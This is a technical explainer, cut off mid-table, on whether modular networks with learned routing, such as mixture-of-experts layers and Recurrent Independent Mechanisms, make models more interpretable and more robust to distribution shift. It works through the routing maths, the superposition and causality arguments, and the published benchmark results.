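# Do modular, attention-routed networks improve interpretability and robustness to distribution shift?

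## What is a modular network with learned routing?

A neural network computes an output from an input using parameters, which are numbers set during training. A dense (or monolithic) network uses all of its parameters for every input. A modular network contains sub-networks, called modules, each with its own parameters, and runs only some of them for a given input. Another component, the router, scores the modules for each input and selects which ones to run. The routing is learned if training sets the router's parameters as well as the modules'.

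*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) points out that language models use this design chiefly for efficiency, because a model can store a great deal while running only a small part of itself on each word. Researchers have hoped for two other benefits. If each module did one recognisable job, a person could read the network module by module. And if a change in one part of the world disturbed only the modules concerned with that part, the network would lose less accuracy under distribution shift, which is any difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on. The design doesn't guarantee either benefit, because training adjusts the router to improve predictions, and that objective has no term for interpretability or robustness.

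### Scores, weights and top-k routing

*Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes fixed routing, in which a designer assigns modules by hand (one per language, for instance), from learned routing. It also distinguishes soft routing, in which all modules run and the router's scores only set how much each output counts, from hard routing, in which some modules do not run. Top-k routing combines the two. The router scores every module, the k highest-scoring modules run, and the network adds up their outputs, each weighted according to its module's score. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) calls this the de facto strategy in modern language models.

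Take four modules, A to D, with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, and let k be 2. A and B run. The usual recipe for their weights is the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. A gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, and B gets about 0.27. The result is 0.73 times A's output plus 0.27 times B's. C and D stay idle and cost nothing beyond the computing of their scores. The routing sparsity, meaning active modules divided by available ones, is 2/4 = 0.5. (A smaller ratio counts as sparser, which takes some getting used to.)

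Models differ in how they turn scores into weights. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, keep the top k scores and then apply the softmax, as in the example. Other models apply the softmax to all the scores and then keep the top k. Li (2025) notes in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* that both orders select the same modules, because the softmax preserves the ranking, and give the same weights if the selected weights are rescaled to sum to one. Instead of a softmax, the model in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) passes each score separately through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and rescales only the selected values.

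| Module | Score | Softmax over all four | Top-2 weight, softmax | Top-2 weight, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

So the same scores can look like a clear preference for A in one model and a near tie in another, which makes routing weights hard to compare across models.

The cut-off at k also makes the output jump. Suppose B's score falls from 1.0 to 0.1, where it equals C's score and B's weight is about 0.13. If B's score falls slightly further, C replaces B with the same weight, so a tiny change in the input switches which sub-network runs. Shazeer and colleagues called such discontinuities scary in theory but saw no trouble from them in practice. Li is more concerned and treats the all-or-nothing choice as a point of failure, since an error in an early layer feeds every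 later one.

The cut-off affects training as well. Training works by gradients: for each parameter, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error. In the example the error depends on A's and B's weights, so the router learns something about A and B. It learns nothing from this input about C or D, and C and D themselves learn nothing either. (With k = 1 and a softmax after the cut, even the winner's weight is always exactly 1, whatever its score, so the router would learn nothing about anyone. Shazeer and colleagues accordingly train with k above 1.)

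This causes collapse, a training failure in which some modules are rarely or never used. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with points scattered around two straight lines and a few modules that can each fit one line. Ideally, a different module would fit each line. But one module happens to start closer to the data than the others, so the router picks it and it gets the training. The training improves it, so the router picks it again. That module ends up as a poor compromise between the two lines. Designers counter this with a penalty for uneven use or, as in DeepSeek-V3, with an adjustable bonus that the router adds to underused modules' scores when it ranks them.

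### Routing as attention over experts

Attention is the other mechanism that the later evidence depends on. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps for each token a list of numbers, its hidden state. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built a whole architecture, the transformer, around a way of passing information between tokens. Each token produces a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The network compares one token's query with the keys by a dot product: it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, which gives a large number when the two lists point in a similar direction. A softmax turns these matches into weights, and the token receives the weighted sum of the values. In one line, with Q, K and V for the stacked queries, keys and values and d for the length of a key:

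Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The division by √d keeps long keys from producing extreme scores.

Compare the router in a mixture of experts (MoE), a layer that holds many modules, there called experts, and combines the outputs of those that the router selects. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, write its score for expert i as

zᵢ = rᵢ · x

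where x is the token's hidden state and rᵢ is a learned vector belonging to that expert. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) calls this vector the expert's centroid. The correspondence with attention is plain enough: x acts as the query, rᵢ as a key, and the expert's output Eᵢ(x) as the value.

Expert routing resembles attention but differs from it in several ways. In a transformer's self-attention, the keys are computed from the input tokens and change with every text, while an expert's key is a parameter that stays fixed after training. Attention moves information between tokens, whereas an expert processes each token's hidden state separately. Attention computes its values before weighting them, but an expert computes its output only after being selected, which saves computation because unselected experts don't run. Ordinary attention also gives every candidate some weight, however small, while top-k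 routing gives most of them exactly zero.

Some designs come closer to real attention over experts. The layer in *Mixture of A Million Experts* (2024) is probably the closest, because a separate query network transforms the hidden state before it is compared with the experts' keys. *Attention-Aware Routing* (2026) gives the router a window of recent attention weights as well as the hidden state. *Router Upcycling* (Ran, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) forms several queries from each token, matches each one to the experts' keys and adds up the scores. Its small model averaged 45.8 on ten benchmarks, against 43.8 for the same model with a standard router. Every step from hidden state to summed score is linear, so the sum reduces to a single vector per expert, as in the standard router. Since the scoring rule is no more expressive, the improvement must come from where training starts (the queries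 and keys are taken from a trained model's attention layers) and how it proceeds.

Ahrac and colleagues show that when a token goes to expert i, the gradients for the router vector rᵢ and for the expert's input weights both point along x. The router vector and the expert therefore accumulate updates from the same tokens. In three language models, tested on the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles, higher router scores went with stronger responses inside the selected expert. This is evidence that the router and expert respond to the same inputs, but it doesn't show what the expert does with them.

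The penalty against collapse weakens this match, because it sends every token's gradient to every router vector. This can make the experts harder for the router to distinguish. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the balancing method and measured how similar the router vectors were, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The average similarity was between 0.57 and 0.63 with the penalty, depending on the layer, and between 0.13 and 0.32 with adjustable bonuses.

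### Two families of modular network

The evidence comes mostly from two kinds of system. In the recurrent kind, the network goes through a sequence step by step and each module carries its own memory. The routing here is literally attention, and it runs in the opposite direction from routing in an MoE. In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019), the queries come from the modules and the keys from the input, and only the modules that best match the current input read it and update their memory.

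The second kind puts experts inside a transformer. A transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which is a small network that processes each token separately. An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward part with many such networks, the experts, and a router. The large model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 61 layers, each with 384 routed experts and one shared expert that every token uses. Six of the 384 run for each token, a routing sparsity of about 0.016. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. In the first three layers, a fixed formula assigns experts by the token's identity, so the routing there is not learned.

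The experts share no parameters, but they all add their outputs to the same running sum, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The model keeps one such sum for each token, starting from the token's initial list of numbers. Every layer reads the sum and adds its own result, so a later layer can delete earlier information only by adding its negative. An expert in layer 40 therefore works on a sum to which the selected experts of 39 earlier layers have already added, with no marker for which expert contributed what. Still, because the final state is a sum, researchers can split it into contributions and estimate how far a given expert pushed the model towards a given next word.

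The idea is older than either family. Shazeer and colleagues trace it to the 1991 paper "Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" by Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton, in which the mixture was the whole model. In 2013 Eigen and colleagues stacked two mixtures as layers of one deeper network. Neural module networks, which assemble modules to suit each question, followed in 2016. A year later Shazeer and colleagues made the routing sparse and placed up to thousands of experts, with up to 137 billion parameters, between the layers of a recurrent language model. Lepikhin and colleagues then used the layer in transformers, sending each token to two experts, and Fedus and colleagues did the same with one expert per token. In 2026 Herbst and colleagues described MoE as the dominant choice for scaling language models.

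### What counts as shift, and what counts as interpretable

"Robust to distribution shift" can mean quite different things. The shifts that look mildest give the network more of what it saw in training, such as a longer sequence or more objects. Goyal and colleagues, for example, train a network to remember a short string across 50 blank steps and then test it across 200. In another task, a network learns to predict the motion of four bouncing balls and is then tested on six to eight.

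A distribution shift can also involve new combinations of familiar parts. Pfeiffer and colleagues give the example of Guaraní, a South American language with no annotated data for training a grammatical parser. One can train a module for Guaraní and a module for parsing separately, then combine them, though the combination may not work. Success on unseen combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalisation. In a new domain, the parts themselves may be unfamiliar. A model that learned from newspapers and then meets hospital notes faces unfamiliar words, facts and habits of writing all at once, and it may have no module for any of them. A good result on longer sequences is therefore weak evidence of robustness to new domains. It also matters whether the network must handle the new data as it is or may train on them first. Pfeiffer and colleagues count it as robustness if a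 local change requires updating only the affected modules, which is a claim about how little of the network needs retraining.

"Interpretable" also has weaker and stronger senses. In the weakest, it means that someone can label a component, for example by calling an expert "closing brackets" because the texts that reach it are full of them. A stronger sense requires the label to be faithful, that is, to match what the component does in the computation. Herbst and colleagues explain that a label can meet the first requirement without meeting the second, because the router may select an expert for a token and the expert may then output something close to zero. Testing the label requires looking at what the expert adds to the residual stream, or removing the expert (an ablation) and checking whether the model gets worse at closing brackets in particular.

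Individual neurons, the single numbers inside a network's layers, are often hard even to label. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Two neurons can represent two concepts as perpendicular directions, which don't interfere. They can also represent three concepts, at 120 degrees to one another, if the concepts seldom occur together and the network can still function with some interference. At least one neuron must then respond to more than one concept. With thousands of neurons, a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular, and the neurons become correspondingly hard to interpret.

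In the most demanding sense, a network is interpretable if a person can follow its whole computation from input to output. Elhage and colleagues compare this to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code, and they attempted it only for transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts. For an MoE, it would require faithful labels for all the experts, as well as knowing why the router chose particular experts for a token and how later layers use the sum of their outputs. In *DeepSeek-V4*'s large model, a single layer allows more than four trillion sets of six experts.

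## Why expect modules to help interpretation and robustness?

### The argument for robustness

The hope that modules will make networks robust comes from research on causality. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) explains the idea with weather stations. One dataset gives the altitude and average temperature of stations in Austria, and another does the same for Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of high and low stations, so the overall pattern of altitudes and temperatures differs. But the physics that makes high places colder is nearly the same on both sides of the border. With A for altitude and T for temperature, there are two ways to write the probability of finding a station with a given altitude and temperature:

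P(A, T) = P(A) · P(T | A)

P(A, T) = P(T) · P(A | T)

P(T | A) means the probability of a temperature given the altitude. Both formulas fit the Austrian data equally well. The first follows the direction of cause and effect, and only P(A) has to change when a model with that structure is applied to Switzerland. In a model with the reverse structure, both parts will generally have to change, because the mix of altitudes affects both how common each temperature is and how likely each altitude is at a given temperature.

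The principle of independent causal mechanisms holds that the process behind the data consists of autonomous mechanisms, so changing one doesn't change the others and knowing one gives no information about the others. The quantities involved can still be correlated, as altitude and temperature strongly are. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis adds that small changes in the data usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. "Small" and "usually" are imprecise, and whether the hypothesis holds for a given kind of data is an empirical question.

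*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) applies the principle to neural network design, and Goyal and colleagues named their recurrent modules after the principle. They give the example of two balls that each follow their own dynamics nearly all the time and strongly affect each other only when they collide.

The argument for modules assumes that the data come from largely separate mechanisms and that a typical shift changes few of them. It also assumes that the network has a module for each mechanism and that the router picks the module whose mechanism is active. A typical shift would then make only a few modules wrong. The rest would still work, and any retraining could be limited to the affected modules.

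Goyal and colleagues argue that a dense network would have to set a large share of its connections to zero to learn the same separation. Suppose every hidden unit in a recurrent network feeds back into every other, and the network models k unrelated processes with an equal share of its units for each. To keep the processes fully apart, every connection between units of different groups must be exactly zero. Of the n² connections among n units, k · (n/k)² = n²/k lie within a group, so the fraction that must be zero is (k − 1)/k. For k = 6 this is 83%, so a network with 600 units would need zeros in 300,000 of its 360,000 recurrent connections. A modular network starts without most of those connections. However, this count assumes exact separation. A dense network with very small weights between groups might do almost as well, and the argument doesn't establish how small those weights would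 have to be.

### Does a modular model adapt faster?

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) tried to quantify the benefit for retraining in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*. They consider two variables, A and B, each with N possible values, where A causes B. A table for P(A) has N − 1 free parameters, since the probabilities must sum to one, and a table for P(B | A) has N(N − 1). If only P(A) changes, the causal model has to relearn N − 1 numbers. The reversed model, which uses tables for P(B) and P(A | B), has to relearn both, which is N² − 1 numbers. With N = 10, the causal model relearns 9 numbers and the reversed model relearns 99.

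They also prove that new data leave the right parts of the causal model alone, on average. The expected gradient is zero for a module if it has the correct causes as its inputs, learned its mechanism correctly the first time and the mechanism hasn't changed since. In 10,000 simulated runs with N = 10, the causal model did adapt faster. Its lead was greatest in the first 10 to 20 examples, and with enough data the two models ended up equally good. The advantage matters when new data are scarce, then. (The "meta-transfer objective" turns this around and uses the speed of adaptation as a training signal, to find out which variable is the cause.)

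Counting parameters is a weak justification. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* that the standard guarantees for gradient training typically depend on how far the parameters have to move, not how many have to change. When the cause changes, distance still supports the original claim, because the squared distance is at least N times greater for the reversed model. There is no such guarantee when the effect changes. For changes that cut the link, so that B no longer depends on A, Le Priol and colleagues found cases in which the reversed model starts closer to its target parameters.

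They then ran simulations with 20 values per variable and 100 random starting distributions. When they drew the distributions as Bengio and colleagues did, the reversed model was faster after changes to the effect, although the causal model was still faster on a balanced average of both kinds of change. When they drew sparser distributions, the causal model was only slightly faster after changes to the cause, and neither model was consistently faster after changes to the effect. So having fewer modules to change doesn't guarantee faster adaptation.

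A later comparison, *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022), is mildly encouraging. Causal models adapted slightly faster than models with other structures, and their updates stayed mostly within the modules whose mechanisms had changed. The two-variable results may not fully carry over to learned routing, because the researchers in those experiments fixed the modules by hand, so no router had to find them.

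### The argument for interpretability

The argument that modules should be easier to interpret starts with the conditions that cause superposition, in which a network stores more features (roughly, concepts) than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, a network stored only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Letting features overlap worked better the rarer they were.

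Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, argue that routing changes this trade-off. In a dense network, a direction reserved for a rare feature uses computation on every input, though most inputs lack the feature. In an MoE, it uses computation only when the router selects the expert that contains it. A feature also interferes only with other features in the same expert. They reason that an expert that receives a narrow range of inputs has few features to represent, so it needs less overlap between them, which makes the features easier to interpret.

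Dividing a layer into experts reduces the number of feature pairs that could interfere. If a dense layer stores 20 features in eight dimensions, 190 pairs could interfere. If four experts each store five of those features in two dimensions, only 40 pairs could. Each expert still has 2.5 features per dimension, though, so it is as crowded as the dense layer. The more important advantage is probably that an MoE can have more dimensions in total for the same amount of computation.

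Chaudhari and colleagues show by construction that enough experts could eliminate the overlap between features. Suppose there are 100 features, no input contains more than five of them, and every possible set of five has its own five-dimensional expert. If the router always picks the matching expert, no features need to overlap. This requires 75,287,520 experts, whereas real models have hundreds per layer, so the construction shows only that eliminating overlap is possible in principle.

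A further difficulty is that sending medical text to one expert and poetry to another doesn't reduce the number of features active in a single medical token, because the expert still receives the token's whole hidden state. That number matters because, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of their number.

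Individual neurons may be hard to interpret even when features don't overlap. Two features can have perpendicular directions that each combine the same two neurons, so both neurons respond to both features. Chaudhari and colleagues call a model "more monosemantic" when it has less superposition, whether or not its features line up with individual neurons. They found less superposition in toy MoEs than in dense models, but this is a weaker result than finding neurons that each respond to only one feature.

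Superposition theory can also be a reason to doubt that experts will be readable. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) note in *RouterInterp* that text contains far more fine-grained topics than any layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. To avoid interference, the topics that share an expert should be ones that rarely occur together, such as anatomy and tax law. A router that limits interference would therefore tend to send unrelated topics to the same expert, which can apply a different transformation to each.

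The penalty against collapse may have a similar effect, because it trains the router to spread the tokens of each batch over all the experts. If a batch contains only a few topics, tokens on one topic must go to many experts. This second argument depends on small batches, and Lasy and colleagues note that OLMoE, one of the models they study, was trained on batches of four million tokens. The first argument does not require small batches. Combined with the argument from Chaudhari and colleagues, it suggests that an expert could contain cleanly separated features and still have no single function that a person could name.

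### Four premises

Both arguments need more than an architecture with modules in it. They need the following to be true:

1. The world, or at least the task, divides into parts that are largely separate and that change separately.
2. The modules line up with those parts.
3. The router still chooses the right modules when the data shift.
4. The modules interact little.

Whether the world divides into separate parts is hard to check directly. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, describe this division as a key intuition behind modular systems, but real data distributions are complex and unknown, so they test modular networks on synthetic data whose rules they wrote themselves. The intuition is plausible for bouncing balls, but it is much less clear what the separate parts of language would be, and moving from newspapers to hospital notes might change most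 of them at once.

Even if the world divides cleanly into parts, the modules may also fail to match those parts. Training favours whatever division lowers the error, and the unrelated assortments that Lasy and colleagues describe might lower it more than the division a person would choose.

The premise about routing is easy to overlook because the causal argument has no equivalent. The weather-station model uses all its parts every time, whereas a routed network chooses its parts using a learned function of the input, which distribution shift can affect like any other learned function. A module that would handle the new data perfectly doesn't help if the router doesn't select it. Routing also creates a different risk for interpretation, because a label that fits an expert on familiar text may stop fitting once the router sends that expert unfamiliar text.

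Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested how interaction between modules affects their specialization. They varied the number of connections between two dense sub-networks that had to communicate to solve a task. The sub-networks took on separate functions only when the connections were extremely sparse, and even a moderate number of connections entangled their functions. This is a reason to doubt that experts in MoE language models have separate functions, because every expert adds to a residual stream that all later layers read. The result doesn't prove that those experts are entangled, since the networks tested were small and had no router choosing between them, but it shows that dividing parameters into modules isn't enough to separate their functions.

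### Are modules necessary, and are they the cause?

One objection is that a dense network may already be modular in a way that looking at individual neurons doesn't reveal. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three levels of modularity. At the strictest level, different computations use different neurons. At the next, they may share neurons but occupy perpendicular subspaces, which a rotation can separate. At the loosest, separating them requires a more general linear map, with a limit on how much it may stretch the space.

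Across vision models, language models and recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues often found modularity in subspaces where there was none in neurons. Some of the recurrent networks had learned several cognitive tasks, and earlier work had concluded that they lacked modular structure. But Saha and colleagues found double dissociations in them: interfering with one subspace damaged one task and spared another, and interfering with a second subspace did the reverse. Functions can therefore be separable without explicit modules. The remaining advantage of explicit modules is that their boundaries are known in advance, whereas someone has to search for a subspace after training.

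*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) is less favourable to dense networks. It searched trained networks for modules, defined as the subsets of weights that particular operations need. The modules it found tended not to support compositional solutions, in which a network reuses the same module wherever the same operation occurs. The paper suggests that this is because ordinary weights must both transform the data and route them to the right place, and learning to route as well as transform is hard. If that's right, it is an argument for a separate router.

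Mittal and colleagues warn that a modular network may outperform a dense one for reasons other than specialisation, such as being easier to train. A better score on shifted data is therefore not enough to support the claim that specialisation caused the improvement. One would also want to know whether the modules had taken on separate functions.

### Different experts, nearly the same predictions

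A modular network can predict very well without having learned the "right" experts, because different sets of experts can produce the same output. Suppose two experts always run together, each with a weight of one half. Outputs of 3 and 5 combine to give 4, and so do outputs of 1 and 7, so both pairs fit the training data equally well. Anyone who examines the experts one at a time will describe the two networks differently. The networks' predictions can also differ under distribution shift. If new data lead the router to use weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first network gives 3.6 and the second 2.8. In a large model, fewer sets of experts produce the same outputs, because each expert runs with many different partners and at many different weights, but there may still be more than one.

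This is a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the data determine the parts of a model or only their combined effect. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) study it for a Gaussian mixture of experts in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*. For each observation, their model draws one active expert using the router's probabilities, rather than adding the experts' outputs. The observation then follows a bell curve of known width centred on that expert's prediction.

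A small example shows why recovery is hard. Let the width (the standard deviation) be 1. Two experts that predict 0 and 0.2, with equal probability, produce observations with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1.01. Two experts that predict −0.1 and 0.15, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, produce the same mean and variance. Only a very slight skew distinguishes the two cases, and detecting it under so much noise takes a lot of data. With more active experts, different mixtures can match even more closely, because a different set of k predictions and probabilities can match the first 2k − 2 moments of the distribution, of which the mean and variance are the first two.

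The bounds of Nguyen and colleagues reflect this. Write Δ for the separation, which is the average gap between the two most similar experts' predictions, and n for the number of observations. The error of the predicted distribution shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), whatever the separation. The error in the individual experts has an additional factor. Leaving out constants, the bounds are:

all k experts active: Δ^−(2k−2) · √(log n / n)

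K of the k experts active: Δ^−(2K−2) · √(log n / n)

With eight experts and a separation of 0.5, the factor is 0.5^−14 = 16,384 when all eight are active and 0.5^−2 = 4 when only two are. The rest of the bound shrinks with roughly the square root of n, so making up for a factor of 4 takes about 16 times as much data, while making up for 16,384 takes about 268 million times as much. This appears to be a strong argument that sparse routing makes experts easier to identify.

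But these are upper bounds on how fast the error grows, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether it actually grows that fast. The constants also differ between the two cases, so the ratio of 4,096 is not a measured advantage. The dense case also improves if the eight experts form four well-separated pairs and the fitted experts stay with the right pairs. The exponent then depends on the size of the largest group, and the factor drops to 4 even with all eight active.

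The sparse bound also guarantees less than the dense one. It covers an expert only where that expert is active, and only in regions of the input that are common enough. A fitted expert may even match different true experts in different regions. Extending the guarantee to all regions makes the bound shrink much more slowly as the number of observations n grows. For linear experts with two active and a fixed separation, it shrinks only with the fourteenth root of log n / n. At a million observations that root is still about 0.45, while the square root is below 0.004.

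The setting is also much simpler than a language model. The number of experts is known, the fit is assumed to be the best possible, which training may not reach, and the assumptions exclude general networks of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. Most importantly, the data comes from true experts that can be recovered. A language model with 384 experts has no true set to recover, because internet text was not generated that way. The nearest equivalent is to ask whether two training runs would produce the same experts.

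Nguyen and colleagues show that when only one expert is active, the function the router selects at each input can be recovered at the basic rate, even if some experts are identical. That guarantee doesn't cover what an expert would do with inputs that the router now sends elsewhere, and after a distribution shift the expert may receive those inputs.

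## How do Recurrent Independent Mechanisms work, and how well do they handle shift?

Recurrent Independent Mechanisms (RIMs) apply the causal argument to a network that learns its own modules. In an LSTM (long short-term memory), the usual dense recurrent network, every number in the hidden state, or memory, can affect every other number at every step. Goyal and colleagues divide the hidden state into modules, typically six of 100 numbers each, and let only some modules change at each step.

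### One time step

A step begins with each module reading the input. The network first adds a row of zeros, called the null input, to the rows of the actual input, which gives a matrix X. Module k then uses its own state hₖ to form a query and reads from X by attention:

Aₖ = softmax(hₖWₖ(XE)ᵀ / √d) XU

Here Wₖ, E and U are learned matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The null input gives a module something to attend to when the actual input is irrelevant to it. The null input is all zeros, so its key is also all zeros and its score is always 0. If the actual input has one row and its score for module k is s, the softmax puts a weight of 1 / (1 + eˢ) on the null input and the rest on the actual input.

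The network then activates a fixed number of modules, choosing those with the least weight on the null input. For example, if four modules score the input at 2, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, and the null input at 0, their weights on the null input are 0.12, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.73. If two modules can be active, the first two are chosen. The null input's value is also zero, so the two active modules receive the input's value multiplied by 0.88 and 0.62. Because the number of active modules is fixed, two would update even if all four put most of their weight on the null input.

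Each active module now runs its own small LSTM on its state and on what it has read. The inactive modules keep their states exactly as they were:

h̃ₖ = LSTMₖ(hₖ, Aₖ) if module k is active

h̃ₖ = hₖ if it is not

Finally, the active modules read from all the modules, including the inactive ones, through a second attention step. With qₖ for the active module's new query, and K and V for the keys and values of all the modules:

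new hₖ = h̃ₖ + softmax(qₖKᵀ / √d) V

An inactive module skips this step too, so its state passes unchanged to the next time step while other modules can still read it.

Unlike an MoE, Goyal and colleagues' implementation doesn't save computation, because it updates every module and then discards the updates of the inactive ones. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), who proposed a rival design in *RigLSTM*, timed RIMs and an LSTM on small images. RIMs took 661 milliseconds per batch and the LSTM took 66, with about three million parameters each.

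Memory is the clearest example of a possible advantage under distribution shift. At each step, an LSTM multiplies its stored numbers by a learned factor, usually a little below 1. If the factor is 0.99, 61% of a stored number remains after 50 steps and 13% after 200. An inactive module keeps its stored numbers unchanged for any number of steps. But this helps on sequences longer than those in training only if the router still leaves that module inactive.

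### Longer gaps and larger images

Goyal and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which the network is given ten random digits followed by a run of blanks, and must then reproduce the digits. They trained the models with 50 blanks and tested them with 200. With 50 blanks, every model had a cross-entropy loss of 0.00, where a lower loss means the model gave the right answer more probability. With 200 blanks, all four of the RIM networks they compared stayed at 0.00, while two LSTMs rose to 3.56 and 4.32. A Neural Turing Machine, which has a separate memory that it reads and writes by attention, rose to 2.54, and a transformer rose to 0.54. A relational memory network, whose memory slots all exchange information at every step, rose to only 0.13.

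If these losses are averages per digit in natural logarithms, guessing evenly among the nine possible digits would give a loss of 2.2. The LSTMs therefore did worse than guessing, because they gave high probability to wrong digits. The relational memory gave the right digit a typical probability of about 88%. It has no router, so attention between parts of a memory seems to provide much of the benefit by itself.

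In the ablations, a network with a single module and no input attention had a test loss of 0.2. A softmax over one module always gives it a weight of 1, so the second attention step in this network just adds a linear transformation of the state to the state itself. That small change to an LSTM accounts for most of the improvement, without any division into modules. Dividing the state into two, five or six modules without input attention gave higher losses, between 0.7 and 2.9. So the remaining improvement, from 0.2 to 0.00, seems to need both modules and routing.

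Routing wasn't enough without communication between modules either. When Goyal and colleagues removed that communication, the networks failed to learn the task fully even with 50 blanks, and their losses with 200 blanks ranged from 0.56 to 5.0. The number of active modules mattered less. With nine modules, the loss was 0.00 when three, four or five were active, and it rose gradually to 0.24 with all nine. Having too few active modules also made the network harder to train, and the loss was 0.15 with only two active.

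A harder test uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network reads an image one pixel at a time and then identifies the digit. Goyal and colleagues trained on images of 14 by 14 pixels and tested on larger versions, which had longer strokes and empty stretches and increased the sequence length from 196 steps to as many as 576. The scores are the percentage of digits identified correctly, averaged over three trials. Guessing would score about 10%.

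| Model | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIMs, 6 of 6 modules active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| RIMs, 5 of 6 active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| RIMs, 4 of 6 active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| LSTM, 300 units | 86.8 | 42.3 | 25.2 |
| LSTM, 600 units | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Recurrent Entity Network | 89.2 | 52.4 | 23.5 |
| Relational memory | 89.6 | 54.2 | 27.8 |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | 87.2 | 44.1 | 19.8 |
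| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

(The Recurrent Entity Network and the Differentiable Neural Computer are two other recurrent networks with divided or external memories.)

With four active modules, RIMs are well ahead at 19 by 19, but sparser routing doesn't steadily improve the result. Five active modules did worse than six at both larger sizes, and worse than the larger LSTM at 19 by 19. The result with four may depend partly on luck or tuning, and the table doesn't show the spread across the three trials. Picking the best of three RIM settings by their scores on the larger images also favors RIMs, since most of the other models have only one setting. At 24 by 24, even the best network is wrong more often than right, so it is robust only to a modest change in size.

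*Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mittal, Lamb and colleagues, 2020) reports a second set of runs, in which RIMs score 67.1% at 19 by 19, about six points lower than in the first set, and the same 38.1% at 24 by 24. RIMs' lead over an LSTM is larger than this variation, but the differences between similar modular designs may not be.

### Balls, distractors and noise

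The bouncing-ball videos fit the assumptions behind RIMs unusually well. Goyal and colleagues trained networks on videos of four balls and tested them on videos of six to eight, and also did the reverse. They also tested scenes with a "curtain" that hides part of the view. Each network saw 15 real frames and then predicted the next 35 from its own output. RIMs predicted better than LSTMs in every test, and doubling the LSTM's size from 256 to 512 units barely changed the gap.

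Those results appear mostly as plots. Wang and colleagues reimplemented the network because they had no source code for this task. They give numerical results for the first ten predicted frames. The errors below are the best of five runs.

| Trained on | Tested on | LSTM | RIMs | RigLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 balls | 4 balls | 39.2 | 32.4 | 30.5 |
| 6–8 balls | 4 balls | 54.5 | 44.3 | 42.6 |
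| 6–8 balls | 6–8 balls | 28.8 | 32.6 | 31.5 |
| 4 balls | 6–8 balls | 72.8 | 57.1 | 49.2 |

A fair measure of robustness compares each network with a copy trained on the right number of balls. On six to eight balls, training on the wrong number adds 44.0 to the LSTM's error and 24.5 to that of RIMs. On four balls, it adds 15.3 for the LSTM and 11.9 for RIMs. When both were trained on six to eight balls, the LSTM had the lower error on them, so RIMs have an advantage there only under shift. Still, the error of RIMs rises by three quarters when they are tested on more balls than they were trained on.

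Goyal and colleagues checked whether each module follows one ball by letting each of six modules see only one horizontal strip of the picture, with four modules active at a time. Early in training, the active modules were mostly those whose strips contained balls. This match weakened as training went on, even though the predictions improved. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a ball moving predictably doesn't need constant attention. This makes sense for prediction, but it means an observer can't use the active modules to locate the balls.

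In another test, an agent in a small grid world must fetch a particular object and ignore others. With familiar distractors, the RIMs agent performed perfectly, while the LSTM agent struggled. With new distractors, the RIMs agent was no longer perfect but still did much better than the LSTM agent.

The clearest evidence for sparse routing comes from an experiment in which the networks learned to control a simulated running animal, the "half-cheetah", by imitating an expert. Goyal and colleagues then disturbed the animal's joints, which they had not done during training.

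| Network | Reward in training | Reward with disturbed joints | Share kept |
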